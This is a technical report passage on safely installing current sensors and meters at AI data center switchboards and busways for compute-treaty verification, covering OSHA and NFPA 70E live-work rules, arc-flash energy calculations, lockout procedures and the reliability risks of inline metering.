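Clamping a sensor around the whole cable from a busway to a rack usually doesn't work, even though the cable is insulated and often hangs in the open. The cable usually carries all the live conductors inside one jacket, and their currents add up to almost zero at every moment, so the sensor reads almost nothing. Accuenergy warns against passing more than one phase through the same sensor for this reason. The installer has to reach the separate conductors, which usually means opening the tap-off box or the rack's power inlet, where there are live terminals.

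In a switchboard, the conductors are either bare bars or insulated cables that end on bare bars. A Rogowski coil is thin enough to slide behind a bar, but the installer often can't see where the end of the coil is going. The US rule on electrical work forbids workers from reaching blindly into areas that may contain live parts, so the coil's thinness, its main advantage in a cramped switchboard, is mostly useful when the power is off.

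### The US rule and the cost of stopping work

That rule is section 1910.333 of title 29, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022). An employer must switch off live parts before anyone works on or near them, unless it can show one of two things:

- Switching off would create additional or greater hazards, for example by stopping life-support equipment or an emergency alarm.
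- Switching off is infeasible because of the equipment's design or operational limits. Examples are a test that works only on a live circuit, and a circuit that is integral to a continuous process in a chemical plant.

Parts below 50 V to ground are exempt if they add no danger of burns or arcs. The bars inside many of today's AI racks run at 54 V, just above that limit.

An operator might argue that a training run is a continuous process too. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has addressed a very similar argument. A chip factory wanted to add a 225 A breaker to a live 480 V panel because switching the panel off would have stopped ten machines. OSHA (2006) replied that the exception applies only if an orderly shutdown would create additional hazards. Switching off counts as feasible if it would merely interrupt production. Pausing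 a training run can be expensive, but the software can normally save its state and resume, and the pause would create no obvious physical hazard.

The answer could differ for a circuit that also supplies a fire alarm or systems a hospital depends on. OSHA judges infeasibility case by case. In a letter reproduced by J. J. Keller, it accepted that switching off a 110 V control circuit appeared to be infeasible.

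Busway manufacturers sell "hot swappable" tap-off boxes, which they design for plugging into a live busway. OSHA (2025) treats plugging in or removing a tap-off box as work near exposed live parts, even if the box is designed for it. The employer therefore has to switch off the busway before adding or removing a metered box, unless one of the exceptions applies. OSHA also notes in its letter that the standard discussed next lists an arc flash as a possible result of this task whatever the condition of the equipment.

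### What NFPA 70E adds

NFPA 70E is the workplace electrical safety standard of the National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body. ANSI's online store lists the 2027 edition as the latest. The federal rule sets out when live work is allowed, and NFPA 70E gives much more detail on how to do it.

In its committee draft of the 2027 edition, NFPA (2024) keeps nearly the same two exceptions, though its example of a continuous process isn't limited to chemical plants. An operator may prefer the broader wording but would still have to satisfy OSHA. For live work, the draft requires a written permit, which has to include a justification for leaving the power on, a description of the precautions, the results of the shock and arc-flash assessments, and the signature of a responsible manager, safety officer or owner. Under a treaty, someone on the operator's side could therefore refuse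 live work at any time, and the refusal would often be justified.

The 2027 edition also requires a second person to be present when a job needs a permit that specifies protective equipment against shock or arc flash (Phillips, 2026, *Changes to Article 130*). The second person waits outside the danger area. They must be trained in first aid, resuscitation and how to free someone from a live conductor, but don't have to be a qualified electrical worker (Brainfiller, *2027 NFPA 70E*).

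With the power on, inspectors are limited in how close they can stand. Around exposed fixed parts at 415 V, the draft sets a "limited approach boundary" at 1.0 m and a "restricted approach boundary" at 0.31 m. An inspector who isn't a qualified electrical worker may cross the limited boundary only with a continuous escort, and may never cross the restricted one. At 13.8 kV the distances are 1.5 m and 0.65 m. An inspector can hardly check from a meter away whether the core of a current transformer has closed cleanly. With the power off, the inspector could look closely, take photographs and read the serial number.

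The verifier's electricians would also need information from the operator. The draft requires the host employer to tell a contractor about known hazards and to supply whatever the contractor needs for its risk assessments, which would include the available fault current and the breaker settings. The operator may consider a detailed electrical drawing of the site confidential, so an agreement should provide for this exchange.

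### A British comparison

Britain's Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 also make working on a dead circuit the default. Regulation 14 allows work on or near a live conductor only if it is unreasonable in all the circumstances for the conductor to be dead, it is reasonable for the person to work there while it is live, and the person takes suitable precautions. The regulation does not apply to a conductor whose insulation prevents danger.

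Britain and the United States differ mainly in how they treat cost. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive lets an employer weigh the economic need for live work against the risk and the available precautions, while lost production does not count under OSHA's letter. An operator in Britain therefore has more room to argue for live work, though convenience alone would not be enough. Live work would be difficult to justify at a site that could shut down one feed and keep running on the other.

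An agreement covering several countries could avoid these arguments by making power-off installation the default everywhere. Otherwise, an operator could cite local law to delay an installation, or the verifier's staff could accept risks at one site that would be illegal at another.

### How an arc flash injures people

An arc flash is an explosive release of heat and light when current jumps through air between conductors or to ground. A dropped tool, a loose strand of wire or damaged insulation can start one. The arc vaporizes some of the metal, and the hot vapor conducts electricity, which helps sustain the arc until a breaker or fuse cuts off the current.

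Incident energy is the heat that reaches a surface at a given distance, measured in calories per square centimeter. Bare skin starts to suffer a second-degree burn at about 1.2 cal/cm² (5 J/cm²). The arc-flash boundary is the distance at which the heat falls to this level, and anyone closer needs clothing with a suitable arc rating.

Three things largely determine the incident energy:

- **Clearing time.** The energy is proportional to how long the arc lasts, so a breaker that takes twice as long doubles it.
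- **Distance.** In a cabinet with vertical bars, doubling the distance cuts the energy to about a third.
- **Fault current.** A higher current produces a more powerful arc. But a lower current can be more dangerous if it makes the breaker wait longer before it trips.

According to IAEI Magazine, an arc fault can occur even in a closed cabinet, but shock is a danger only when someone is exposed to live metal. Opening a door or removing a cover to fit a sensor therefore adds a shock hazard and takes away a barrier between the worker and a possible arc.

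### A worked example at the main switchboard

The example uses the low-voltage switchboard described at the start of the report, which receives about 3,480 A at 415 V from a 2.5 MVA transformer. Assume the transformer has an impedance of 6%, a typical value for this size. If the conductors touched solidly, the current would be limited mainly by that impedance:

$$I_{\text{fault}} \approx \frac{3{,}480\ \text{A}}{0.06} = 58{,}000\ \text{A}$$

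The most widely used method for estimating incident energy is IEEE 1584, whose latest edition dates from 2018, as Phillips notes. Its equations first estimate the current through the arc, which is lower than the solid fault current because the arc has its own resistance, and then calculate the heat.

The calculation below is original. It applies the 2018 equations to vertical bars 32 mm apart in a 508 mm cube, a standard size for low-voltage switchgear. The arc carries about 29.7 kA, and the incident energy in cal/cm² is approximately

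$$E = 0.0518\,T\left(\frac{610}{D}\right)^{1.598}$$

where $T$ is the clearing time in milliseconds and $D$ is the worker's distance from the arc in millimeters. The usual working distance for this equipment, measured to the face and chest, is 610 mm.

| Fault current | Clearing time | Incident energy at 610 mm | Arc-flash boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 kA | 50 ms | 2.6 cal/cm² | 1.0 m |
| 58 kA | 100 ms | 5.2 cal/cm² | 1.5 m |
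| 58 kA | 300 ms | 15.5 cal/cm² | 3.0 m |
| 58 kA | 500 ms | 25.9 cal/cm² | 4.2 m |
| 29 kA | 50 ms | 1.6 cal/cm² | 0.7 m |
| 29 kA | 300 ms | 9.6 cal/cm² | 2.2 m |

At 58 kA, the arc delivers 1.2 cal/cm² in 23 ms. A large circuit breaker typically takes around 50 ms to open, even when it trips without deliberate delay, so an unprotected worker would probably be burned even if the breaker worked properly. The same method gives about 1.8 times as much energy if the ends of the bars point at the worker.

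Main breakers often have a deliberate delay of a few tenths of a second so that a smaller breaker downstream can clear a fault first without blacking out the whole switchboard. The delay makes a fault much more dangerous for anyone standing at an open door. Going from 50 to 300 ms raises the energy from 2.6 to 15.5 cal/cm², far beyond what clothing rated at 8 cal/cm² can handle. Many large breakers have a maintenance setting that temporarily removes the delay. If live testing is unavoidable, the operator should use this setting, although a minor fault elsewhere might then trip the main breaker.

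The table also shows that a lower fault current can release more energy if the breaker takes longer to clear it. Halving the current cuts the energy by 38% at the same clearing time. But if the weaker fault takes 300 ms to clear, it releases nearly four times the energy that the stronger one releases in 50 ms. Under IEEE 1584, users therefore repeat the calculation with a reduced arcing current (about 13% lower in this example) and check whether the breaker would respond more slowly.

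The arc-flash hazard is even greater at the terminals between the transformer and the main breaker. The main breaker can't interrupt a fault on its supply side, so the arc burns until protection on the medium-voltage side reacts. If that takes one second, the incident energy reaches 52 cal/cm². To measure the transformer's whole output, a verifier should normally put its sensors just after the main breaker, where the load current is the same and the breaker clears faults much sooner.

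Installers sometimes choose protective clothing from a table in NFPA 70E instead of doing this calculation. According to Phillips, the 2027 edition clarifies that the table's clearing times assume the breaker trips instantaneously. A team that used the table for a breaker with a deliberate delay could be badly underprotected. *Article 110.16 is Clarified in the 2026 NEC* describes the 2024 requirement to label switchboards that are likely to need work while live. Equipment labels are a useful starting point, but they can be wrong if someone has changed the breaker settings since the study they were based on.

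### Making the circuit dead and live again

The steps for isolating a circuit are the same whichever sensor the verifier has chosen. The federal rule and the NFPA draft agree on the sequence, apart from small differences in wording:

1. Find every possible source of supply, using up-to-date drawings. In a data center, these can include generators, UPS units and connections between the A and B sides.
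2. Reduce the load, then open the disconnecting device for each source. A stop button or control switch isn't enough on its own.
3. Where possible, look to see that the contacts have opened or that the breaker has moved fully out of its connected position.
4. Release stored energy, for example by discharging capacitors.
5. Put a lock and a tag on each disconnecting device.
6. Test every conductor for voltage, both to each of the others and to ground. On a circuit with three live conductors, this takes at least six measurements. Check the tester on a known live source before and after.
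7. Fit temporary grounding cables if stored energy or contact with another live circuit could make the conductors live again.

Step 6 is dangerous because the circuit might still be live until the test is complete. Dollard (2026), in *Properly Applying Article 130*, points out that NFPA 70E counts testing for absence of voltage as energized work. Switching off the power therefore greatly reduces the electrician's exposure, but every "dead" installation still includes a short period when the electrician needs full protective equipment.

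The test also has to cover backfeed, which is voltage that arrives from an unexpected direction. For example, a UPS or tie breaker could energize the outgoing side of the main breaker after it is opened. The breaker's incoming terminals stay live regardless. To de-energize the whole switchboard, the operator has to isolate the transformer at the medium-voltage switchgear and every possible source downstream.

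Existing current transformers need a check beyond a voltage test, because their secondary wiring can carry a hazardous current while showing almost no voltage. According to Phillips (2026), in *2027 NFPA 70E Update*, the new edition calls for additional testing, such as a test for absence of current, where a voltage test alone can't establish that a circuit is dead.

Before restoring power, a qualified person checks that nobody has left tools, jumpers or grounding cables inside. The crew then warns everyone nearby, and each worker removes their own lock. If a worker has left the site, the employer can have a designated person remove the lock, but must make sure the worker knows before returning to work. The lock rule gives the verifier some protection, because the operator can't switch the feed back on while the verifier's electrician has the breaker locked. The rule also means the agreement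 should specify what happens if that electrician has to leave.

### Fitting each type of sensor

To install a **split-core transformer**, the electrician checks the model and ratio, connects the secondary leads to the meter, opens the core and places it around one conductor. A mark on the housing shows which side must face the source. The electrician then centers the conductor, closes the latch and fixes the housing so it can't move. On a busbar, screws clamp the bar inside the opening, but the sensor must not carry the bar's weight.

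The electrician installs a **Rogowski coil** in a similar way, passing one end around the conductor, joining the clasp, adding a spacer to keep the conductor centered and connecting the lead to the integrator. The coil is lighter and needs less room, so this may take only a few minutes per conductor.

A crew can fit a **busway unit** by replacing either a tap-off box or the end feed. To replace a tap-off box, the crew shuts down the feed to that rack, unplugs the old box, plugs in the new one and reconnects the rack's cable. Because of the US position on live busways, the crew would normally switch off the whole run, so it makes sense to replace every box on it during the same outage. Replacing the end feed takes longer because the crew has to disconnect the main supply cables and the first section of busway.

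Installing a **solid-core transformer** always requires a dead circuit. For a cable, the electrician disconnects one end, threads it through the ring, reconnects it and tightens the terminal to the specified torque. For a busbar, the crew must unbolt and remove a section of bar, and may have to modify the cabinet to make room. A prudent crew would test the joints and insulation before restoring power. Installing a direct-connected meter is similar, except that the crew connects both ends of the cut circuit to the meter's own terminals.

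Published outage times are hard to find, and the Accuenergy guide doesn't give any, so the estimates below are based on the steps involved. They allow about an hour to isolate and test the circuit and up to an hour to restore it, and they assume the crew has already surveyed the site and prepared the meter's wiring.

| Work | Does the sensor itself require a dead circuit? | Estimated time with the feed off |
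|---|---|---|
| Three split-core transformers and voltage leads | No, but exposed live parts usually do | 2 to 4 hours |
| Three Rogowski coils and voltage leads | No, but exposed live parts usually do | 2 to 4 hours |
| One or more metered tap-off boxes | Under US rules, normally yes | 2 to 5 hours for the run |
| Metered busway end feed | Yes | 4 to 8 hours |
| Three solid-core transformers on cables | Yes | 4 to 8 hours |
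| Three solid-core transformers on busbars | Yes | 8 to 16 hours |

The estimates for busbars are the least certain, because they depend on how much of the cabinet the crew has to take apart. A trial installation on one switchboard would give the parties much better estimates.

Some mistakes become visible only after the power returns. If one of three sensors faces the wrong way, its reading is negative, and on an evenly loaded circuit the total is a third of the true power. If the electrician has swapped two of the voltage leads, the total is close to zero:

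$$\cos(\varphi-120^\circ)+\cos(\varphi+120^\circ)+\cos\varphi = 0$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle by which the current lags the voltage. The electrician should therefore check each phase separately, with a known load on the circuit, before anyone declares the installation complete. The federal exception for testing covers these checks because they need a live circuit, but they are far safer to do from the meter's display with the cabinet closed. Accuenergy advises against simply reversing the leads when a reading is negative, because the fault may be a current sensor paired with the voltage of a different phase.

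### Connecting the voltage leads

Whether a clamp-on installation needs an outage usually depends on the voltage connection. The leads for this connection can be thin because the meter needs only a tiny current from them, but a short circuit in one of them at the switchboard could draw tens of thousands of amperes. Each lead therefore needs a fuse very close to where it joins the main conductor. In the example, the fuse must be able to interrupt 58 kA.

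| Where the voltage comes from | Outage needed | Drawback for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| New fused connection bolted to the bars | Yes | Longest job |
| Spare breaker in the same panel | Usually, because the panel has to be open | The operator could switch the breaker off |
| Fused terminals that already supply the operator's meter | Possibly none, if they are in a separate compartment | Inspectors have to trace the wires to the bars |
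| Test sockets fitted during construction | None | Available only if someone planned for them |

Using existing terminals may avoid an outage, but an operator could insert a resistor or small transformer behind them to make the voltage look lower. A 2% drop in the measured voltage would lower every power reading by 2%, more than the difference between good and mediocre current sensors. To detect this, the verifier could inspect the wiring and compare the terminals with a direct measurement on the bars the next time the circuit is off and open. Measuring sooner would mean working on live bars. An older edition of NFPA 70E exempted voltage measurements by a qualified person from the permit requirement but still required protective equipment, according to SUNY Geneseo's *Live Electrical Work Decision Guide*.

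At medium voltage, the operator would have to install voltage transformers with the equipment dead, or let the verifier use those already there.

### Working on one feed at a time

Where each rack has A and B feeds, the operator can shut down A and let B carry the load while the crew works on A, then switch the load to A while the crew works on B. The racks have no spare supply during the work, but they shouldn't lose power.

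The first check is whether one feed can carry the full load. In the 100 MW example, each pair of transformers supplies about 2.24 MW. Each transformer normally carries half, but with one switched off, the other runs at about 90% of its 2.5 MVA rating. The current in a busway that supplies five 200 kW racks would rise from about 710 A to 1,420 A. If the operator has gradually added equipment without checking this, the remaining breaker might trip as soon as the load transfers. Some equipment may also have only one power cord, or have both cords plugged into the same side.

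Before shutting down a feed, the operator should therefore compare the combined load with the rating of the feed that will stay on, and look for equipment connected to only one feed. It would also be sensible to save the state of any training run and reduce the chips' power limit for a few hours. The crew then works on A, restores it and confirms that both feeds are sharing the load again before starting on B. Waiting a day before starting on B would make a loose connection on A more likely to be noticed while B is still available.

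NVIDIA's racks need three of their four feeds, so the crew can work on only one feed at a time, and the rack has no spare while that feed is out of service.

The longer the work takes, the greater the risk. Suppose a working feed fails once every five years (43,800 hours) on average. Fitting clamp-on sensors to all 160 busways in the example, at three hours each, leaves some group of racks with only one feed for a total of 480 hours. The chance that the remaining feed fails during one of those periods is about 1.1%. With solid-core transformers, at eight hours each, the total is 1,280 hours and the chance is about 2.9%.

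Such a failure would cut power to only five of the 400 racks. But the racks in a large training run work in step, so losing five could stop the whole run until the software restarts from its last saved state. The arithmetic also leaves out human error, which may well be the greater danger. A technician who opens the B breaker by mistake while A is off causes the outage that the second feed was meant to prevent. A simple precaution is to have a second technician read out the breaker's label before anyone operates it.

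The shutdown also gives the verifier a rare chance to check the wiring. When feed A goes off, the power on feed B should rise by roughly what A was carrying. If it rises by much less, some of A's load has stopped or has moved to a supply the verifier doesn't know about. If a rack keeps running when both of its declared feeds are off, it must have another one. Operators will rarely agree to shut off both feeds, but the verifier could ask them to do it for a few racks chosen at random while they are idle.

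### Using construction and planned maintenance

The best time to fit any sensor is before the equipment is first energized. In a factory or on a construction site, a solid-core transformer slips over a bar before the crew bolts the bar in place, and inspectors can examine everything without protective equipment. This requires no extra outage, which removes most of the reason to use split-core sensors. An agreement could require operators to notify the verifier before they order switchboards for a new site, because adding transformers at that stage is much easier than making room for them later.

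At an existing site, the verifier could wait for planned maintenance. Operators periodically take switchboards out of service, one side at a time, to clean them, tighten joints and test breakers. Fitting current transformers during that shutdown adds a few hours to an outage that would have happened anyway. However, a switchboard may go several years between maintenance shutdowns. Meanwhile, the verifier could install clamp-on sensors at the first safe opportunity, then replace them with solid-core ones during the next shutdown.

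Installers should also fit a test switch during the first outage so that later work on the meter doesn't require another. The switch is a small panel of isolating contacts between the sensors and the meter. Its voltage contacts disconnect the meter from the supply. Its current contacts short-circuit each current transformer before disconnecting it, because a conventional transformer with a 1 or 5 A output can generate a dangerous voltage if its secondary circuit opens while the main conductor is carrying current. An electrician can then replace the meter or connect a reference instrument while the racks keep running.

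Accuenergy's A Series transformers have internal protection that prevents the dangerous voltage, so the company says they don't need the short-circuiting contacts. The installer still needs a way to disconnect the meter cleanly from their low-level outputs, and the voltage leads need fuses and isolating contacts with any sensor.

The test switch should go in a separate compartment or a box outside the main cabinet, with no exposed power-circuit parts behind its door. If it sits beside the busbars, the electrician will have to open the live cabinet to reach it, so the next meter replacement will need another outage.

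## Keeping the meter from becoming a point of failure

When a clamp-on sensor fails, the verifier loses data but the racks normally keep running, because the load current doesn't pass through the sensor. Inline installation adds or disturbs joints that carry the load, and a bad joint can cut the power. In the 100 MW example, fitting solid-core transformers at every busway might cause one extra interruption to a group of five racks every five or six years if each rack has a single feed. With A and B feeds, such an interruption might happen about once a century. The second estimate depends almost entirely on how often one mistake disables both feeds, which lacks good data.

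### What each fault does

The table covers faults that appear after installation. It assumes a three-phase circuit with an evenly spread load.

| Fault | Effect on the load | Effect on the data | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed clamp-on sensor | None | Total reads a third low | Alarm when one phase drops to zero; spare sensors on site |
| Loose core | None, unless the sensor falls onto bare metal | Reads low by a plausible amount | Locked latch, firm mounting, comparison with another meter |
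| Shorted voltage lead | None if a fuse clears it; otherwise a possible arc flash and a tripped breaker | Total reads about a third low | Fuse beside the connection to the bar |
| Bad bolted joint | Overheats, and may cut the feed or start an arc | None until the feed fails | Torque check, then a thermal scan under load |
| Failed direct-connected meter | May cut the feed | All data for that feed lost | Second feed, or a transformer-connected meter |
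| Busway tap-off fault | One rack loses a feed; the whole run does if the tap-off breaker fails to clear the fault | That rack's data lost, or the whole run's | Tap-off breaker that trips before the busway's own |
| Opened secondary on a 1 A or 5 A transformer | Normally none | Total reads a third low; the transformer may be damaged | Shorting switch, or a sensor with a low-voltage output |

If a solid-core transformer's winding fails, the consequence is the same as for a clamp-on sensor. Its risk to the load comes from the joints the crew had to undo and remake to install it. A direct-connected meter or a shunt carries the load current itself, so it is a risk as long as it is in service.

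Of the faults that affect only data, a loose core is probably the worst for the verifier. A dead sensor is obvious within seconds, but a loose core that lowers the reading by 1% looks like a slightly lighter load. The operator could also run undeclared work during any gap in the data, whether or not it caused the gap. Five 200 kW racks use 168 MWh in a week, or 1.25% of what all the AI racks in the example use. Meters upstream of the busways would limit this problem, because the verifier could estimate the missing load by subtracting the readings of the working busway meters from the upstream total.

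### Why an open secondary is dangerous

In normal use, the current in a transformer's secondary winding produces a magnetic field that almost cancels the field from the main conductor, so the core is only weakly magnetized and the voltage across the winding is low. SEL explains that if someone disconnects a secondary lead while the main conductor is carrying current, no secondary current can flow to oppose the conductor's field. All of the main current then magnetizes the core.

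A small part of that current is enough to saturate the core. The magnetism therefore stays at its limit for most of each half-cycle and reverses very quickly when the main current passes through zero. The rapid reversal produces a short, high spike of voltage. If $I$ is the main current, $f$ its frequency, $N$ the number of turns, $A$ the core's cross-section, $\ell$ the length of its magnetic path and $\mu_0\mu_r$ the permeability of its steel, the spike is roughly

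$$V_{\text{peak}} \approx \frac{\mu_0\mu_r N A}{\ell} \times 2\pi f\sqrt{2}\,I$$

The 600 A transformer used earlier to calculate air-gap errors has 120 turns and a 5 A output. At full load, it takes only about 1 V to drive that output through a closed secondary circuit with a resistance of 0.2 Ω. If the secondary is open, the formula gives spikes of about 460 V, a hundred times a second. This calculation leaves out energy losses in the steel and any gap in the core, so it shows only the rough size of the spikes.

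A version of the same transformer with a 1 A output would have five times as many turns, and its spikes would reach about 2,300 V. The 1 A output makes long leads easier to use but is more dangerous if the circuit is opened. Transformers for several thousand amperes have both more turns and more current, so their spikes can reach thousands of volts even with a 5 A output.

IEEE C57.13 requires current transformers to survive a minute with the secondary open if the peak voltage stays below 3,500 V. Above that, the secondary needs a voltage-limiting device, according to *Open Secondary Testing of Window-Type Current Transformers* (Subudhi, Joshi and colleagues, 2017). Even a transformer that meets this requirement could give an electrician a severe shock at a much lower voltage.

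The fire risk appears smaller than the shock risk. Subudhi and colleagues ran 63 tests on two transformers, rated 2000:5 and 4000:5, with a main supply of up to 500 V. Their supply couldn't deliver enough current, so they passed the cable through each transformer ten times to multiply its magnetic effect. An open secondary never started a fire elsewhere in the circuit, and the peak voltage fell considerably when they deliberately created an arc. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator that sponsored the work, also reports no overheating or arcing in the insulation of the transformers or cables. The tests did not include insulation that was already damaged. In separate guidance, the NRC reports an expert conclusion that fire studies need not consider this hazard in equipment at 15 kV and below, but should consider it at high voltage. At the example site, fire studies would therefore need to consider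 it only at the grid connection.

### Shorting switches and low-voltage outputs

Unlike shorting a power supply, shorting a current transformer's secondary is safe, because it gives the secondary current an easy path and the current keeps canceling the magnetic field. Schneider Electric's *What are Current Transformer (CT) shorting blocks used for?* says that nobody should open the secondary while current may be passing through the transformer, and that installers need shorting blocks when they fit or service a transformer.

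The test switch recommended earlier does this with "make-before-break" contacts, which Electrical Volt says are common in modern test blocks. If the electrician forgets to remove the short afterwards, the racks are unaffected but the meter reads little or no current on that phase. So the work record should include a reading from each phase before and after the job.

Sensors with a low-voltage output remove most of the hazard. The manufacturer puts a resistor across the winding inside the housing, and the meter reads the small voltage across it, typically about a third of a volt at full load. If a lead comes loose, current still flows through the resistor. ICS Schneider, which sells measuring equipment, says an open input is often harmless with a voltage output. The internal resistor could fail, so a voltage limiter inside the housing is a useful second precaution. A Rogowski coil's output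 stays low even when nothing is connected to it.

A low-voltage output seems the better default for clamp-on sensors in a treaty installation. The main reason to accept a 1 A or 5 A output is to get a transformer and meter in the best accuracy classes, and that setup needs a shorting switch.

### Fuses on the voltage leads

Measuring real power requires voltage leads, so even a clamp-on installation has one part that could interrupt the load. If a lead's insulation wears through against the cabinet, current flows from the busbar to ground through a thin wire. Without a fuse, that fault could develop into an arc or trip the main breaker. A suitable current-limiting fuse can clear a large fault within half a cycle, or 10 ms on a 50 Hz supply, well before a large breaker opens.

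The fuse protects only the wire beyond it, so the short length of wire between the busbar and the fuse needs extra insulation and must be fastened firmly so that it can't rub against metal. Some fused connectors bolt directly to the busbar and leave almost no unprotected wire.

Blown fuses could be a regular source of missing data. The example site's 160 busway metering points have three fuses each, or 480 in total. The Department of the Army's *Survey of Reliability and Availability Information for Power Distribution, Power Generation* (2006) gives a rate of 0.00137 failures a year per fuse for fuses up to 5 kV, estimated from a sample with no failures. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) gives a general rate equivalent to 0.022 a year. At these rates, the site could have anywhere from less than one to about ten failed fuses a year.

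The meter should record which phase has lost its voltage and raise an alarm. To do this reliably, it needs a power supply independent of the circuit it measures. Otherwise, a blown fuse could switch off the meter, and the verifier couldn't easily tell whether a fuse had blown or the operator had shut down the feed.

### Keeping the meter out of trip and control circuits

A current transformer's secondary may also supply a protective relay, which signals a breaker to open. Sharing an existing transformer would spare the verifier an installation, but a fault in the meter's wiring could then affect the load.

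Suppose the meter and an overcurrent relay are in series on one secondary. If a mistake at the meter's terminals shorts that secondary ahead of the relay, the relay receives no current and may not react to a real fault. A similar mistake may make a differential relay shut down healthy equipment. This type of relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it, and trips the breaker if they differ. If one of its current transformers is shorted, the relay measures 1,000 A in and nothing out when 1,000 A is entering and 1,000 A is leaving.

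The verifier should have its own current transformers, used for nothing else. If an existing site has no room for them, the verifier could clamp a sensor around the secondary wire of the operator's current transformer, which would avoid breaking into the relay circuit. The reading would then include the errors of both devices, and the verifier would have to trust the operator's transformer ratio.

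The same separation should apply to the meter's outputs. Many commercial meters have relay contacts that can switch other equipment, and some operators connect meters to the system that controls cooling and breakers. A treaty meter should have no relay contacts, or none that are connected, and should send its data over a separate link. Optical fiber suits this because it does not carry electrical faults between cabinets. A one-way link would also prevent anyone from using the operator's network to change the meter's settings.

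### How many interruptions inline parts add

The calculation below is original and uses failure rates from a Department of the Army survey. The survey's closest entry to a bolted power joint is a cable connection in an underground duct, at up to 600 V. These connections fail 0.00037 times a year, based on eight failures in about 21,600 years of combined service. An electric meter fails 0.00036 times a year. The survey has no entry for current transformers or tap-off boxes.

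To fit three solid-core transformers on busbars, a crew might have to remove a section of each of three bars and remake the joint at both ends. That is six joints, with a combined rate of

$$\delta = 6 \times 0.00037 = 0.00222 \text{ failures a year}$$

A direct-connected meter on a rack feed also has six load-carrying terminals. Adding the meter's own failure rate gives 0.00258 failures a year. Both figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that every failure cuts the feed and count a remade joint as a new one. If the crew can thread the transformers over cables, only three joints need remaking, which halves the first figure.

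With a single path, the example site would have 80 busways and 400 rack feeds. Multiplying these counts by $\delta$ gives 0.18 interruptions a year for transformers at every busway, with each interruption affecting five racks, and 1.03 a year for direct-connected meters, with each affecting one rack. Clamp-on sensors add no load-carrying joints, so they add no such interruptions, but they still have the same small risk from the voltage leads as the inline arrangements.

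With A and B feeds, there are twice as many metering points and twice as many feed failures, but the racks lose power only if the other feed is also down. If each feed fails $\lambda$ times a year and takes $r$ years to repair, the two are down together about $2\lambda^2 r$ times a year. The joints raise each feed's rate from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_0+\delta$, so the increase is

$$2r\left[(\lambda_0+\delta)^2-\lambda_0^2\right] \approx 4r\lambda_0\delta$$

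The table uses the earlier assumption that a feed fails once every five years ($\lambda_0 = 0.2$), and allows 24 hours for a repair. The last row assumes that 5% of the added failures affect both feeds.

| | Solid-core transformers at every busway | Direct-connected meters at every rack feed |
|---|---|---|
| Racks affected each time | 5 | 1 |
| Single path: added interruptions a year | 0.18 | 1.03 |
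| A and B: added failures of one feed a year | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| A and B: both lost by coincidence, a year | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| A and B: both lost through a shared fault, a year | 0.009 | 0.05 |

With transformers at the busways, unrelated faults would take out both feeds at the same time, and so interrupt a group of racks, about once in 2,600 years. Almost all the remaining risk therefore comes from faults with a shared cause.

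Main switchboards have a higher baseline failure rate. The Department of the Army gives 0.00949 failures a year for low-voltage switchgear with bare bars, excluding the breakers, and an average repair time of 7.3 hours, excluding any wait for parts. At that rate, 80 switchboards would have 0.76 failures a year without meters. If unbolting the bars to fit meters raised the rate by a tenth, it would add 0.08 feed failures a year, each affecting one of the two feeds to ten racks. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers gives a general switchgear rate of about 0.0051 a year, which would roughly halve both failure estimates.

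Most of the Army's survey data date from 1991 to 1994. More than half of the contributing sites were power plants or hospitals, and about 15% of the records relied on the memories of maintenance staff. The rates are good enough to show whether an interruption is likely every year or every century, but not to choose between two similar designs. They are also constant over time, whereas a badly made joint may well fail in its first weeks.

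### When one mistake affects both feeds

If the work instructions give the wrong torque, the same crew could leave the joints loose on both feeds, A and B. The joints might survive for months while each feed carries half of the load. When one on A finally fails, B takes the whole load, which doubles its current. Heat in a joint is proportional to the square of the current, so the loose joint on B then produces four times as much. With an extra resistance of 100 microohms, it would go from 50 W at 710 A to about 200 W at 1,420 A. B is therefore most likely to fail after A has failed, when the racks have no other feed.

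The 5% in the table is illustrative because the survey has no data on shared faults. At 1%, transformers at the busways would cause a shared failure about once every 560 years, and at 10%, about once every 56 years. A defective batch of connectors or an incorrect drawing could have the same effect as a wrong torque setting.

Using a different crew for each feed would not help if both crews followed the same faulty instructions. A better precaution is for someone outside the crew to check the torque specification against the manufacturer's document and then check the joints. After the work, the operator can put the full load on one feed at a time for a few hours and scan its joints with a thermal camera through an inspection window. Both feeds stay available to the racks during this test, so a joint that overheats doesn't have to cause an outage. *Reliability and Maintenance of Bolted Busbar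 Connections* (Slade, 2018) covers performance testing and failure mechanisms in more detail.

A second feed does not protect equipment that has only one power cord. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a significant rise in outages linked to such IT devices. For a network switch with one cord, the single-path estimate applies even in a building with two feeds, and losing the switch could stop many racks.

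### Comparing the risk with actual outages

Donnellan and colleagues at the Uptime Institute report on its annual survey of data center operators. Half of the 754 operators in the 2025 survey had had an outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years. Power problems caused 45% of the most recent of these outages, based on 96 answers. A separate survey in early 2026 let respondents choose up to three causes of power outages. They most often chose uninterruptible power supplies (39%), transfer switches (34%) and generators (28%). Meters and current sensors were not among the seven most common answers.

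These figures imply roughly 0.1 power-related outages per operator per year, if outages occur at a steady rate. The estimate for busway transformers with A and B feeds is less than a tenth of that, and it concerns only five racks. The single-path estimate of 0.18 is higher than the survey figure, but each event is much smaller than a typical reported outage. The comparison is rough, partly because many of the operators surveyed have more than one site.

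Losing five racks could still stop a whole training run, but Donnellan and colleagues note that training sites already stop and restart runs repeatedly when computing hardware fails. One extra stop every five or six years would be hard to notice.

Human error is a more realistic concern than worn-out parts. In the 2026 survey, 92% of respondents said it had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, and installation problems were among the common forms. Two of the worst outages of 2025 began during work on supporting equipment. In South Korea, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a government facility. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. At a CyrusOne data center used by the exchange operator CME, a procedural error during cooling maintenance stopped trading systems for 11 hours.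 Neither outage involved a meter, and Donnellan and colleagues trace none of the outages they describe to one. That is mildly reassuring, but the survey's categories are so broad that a failed meter connection could easily fall under "power".

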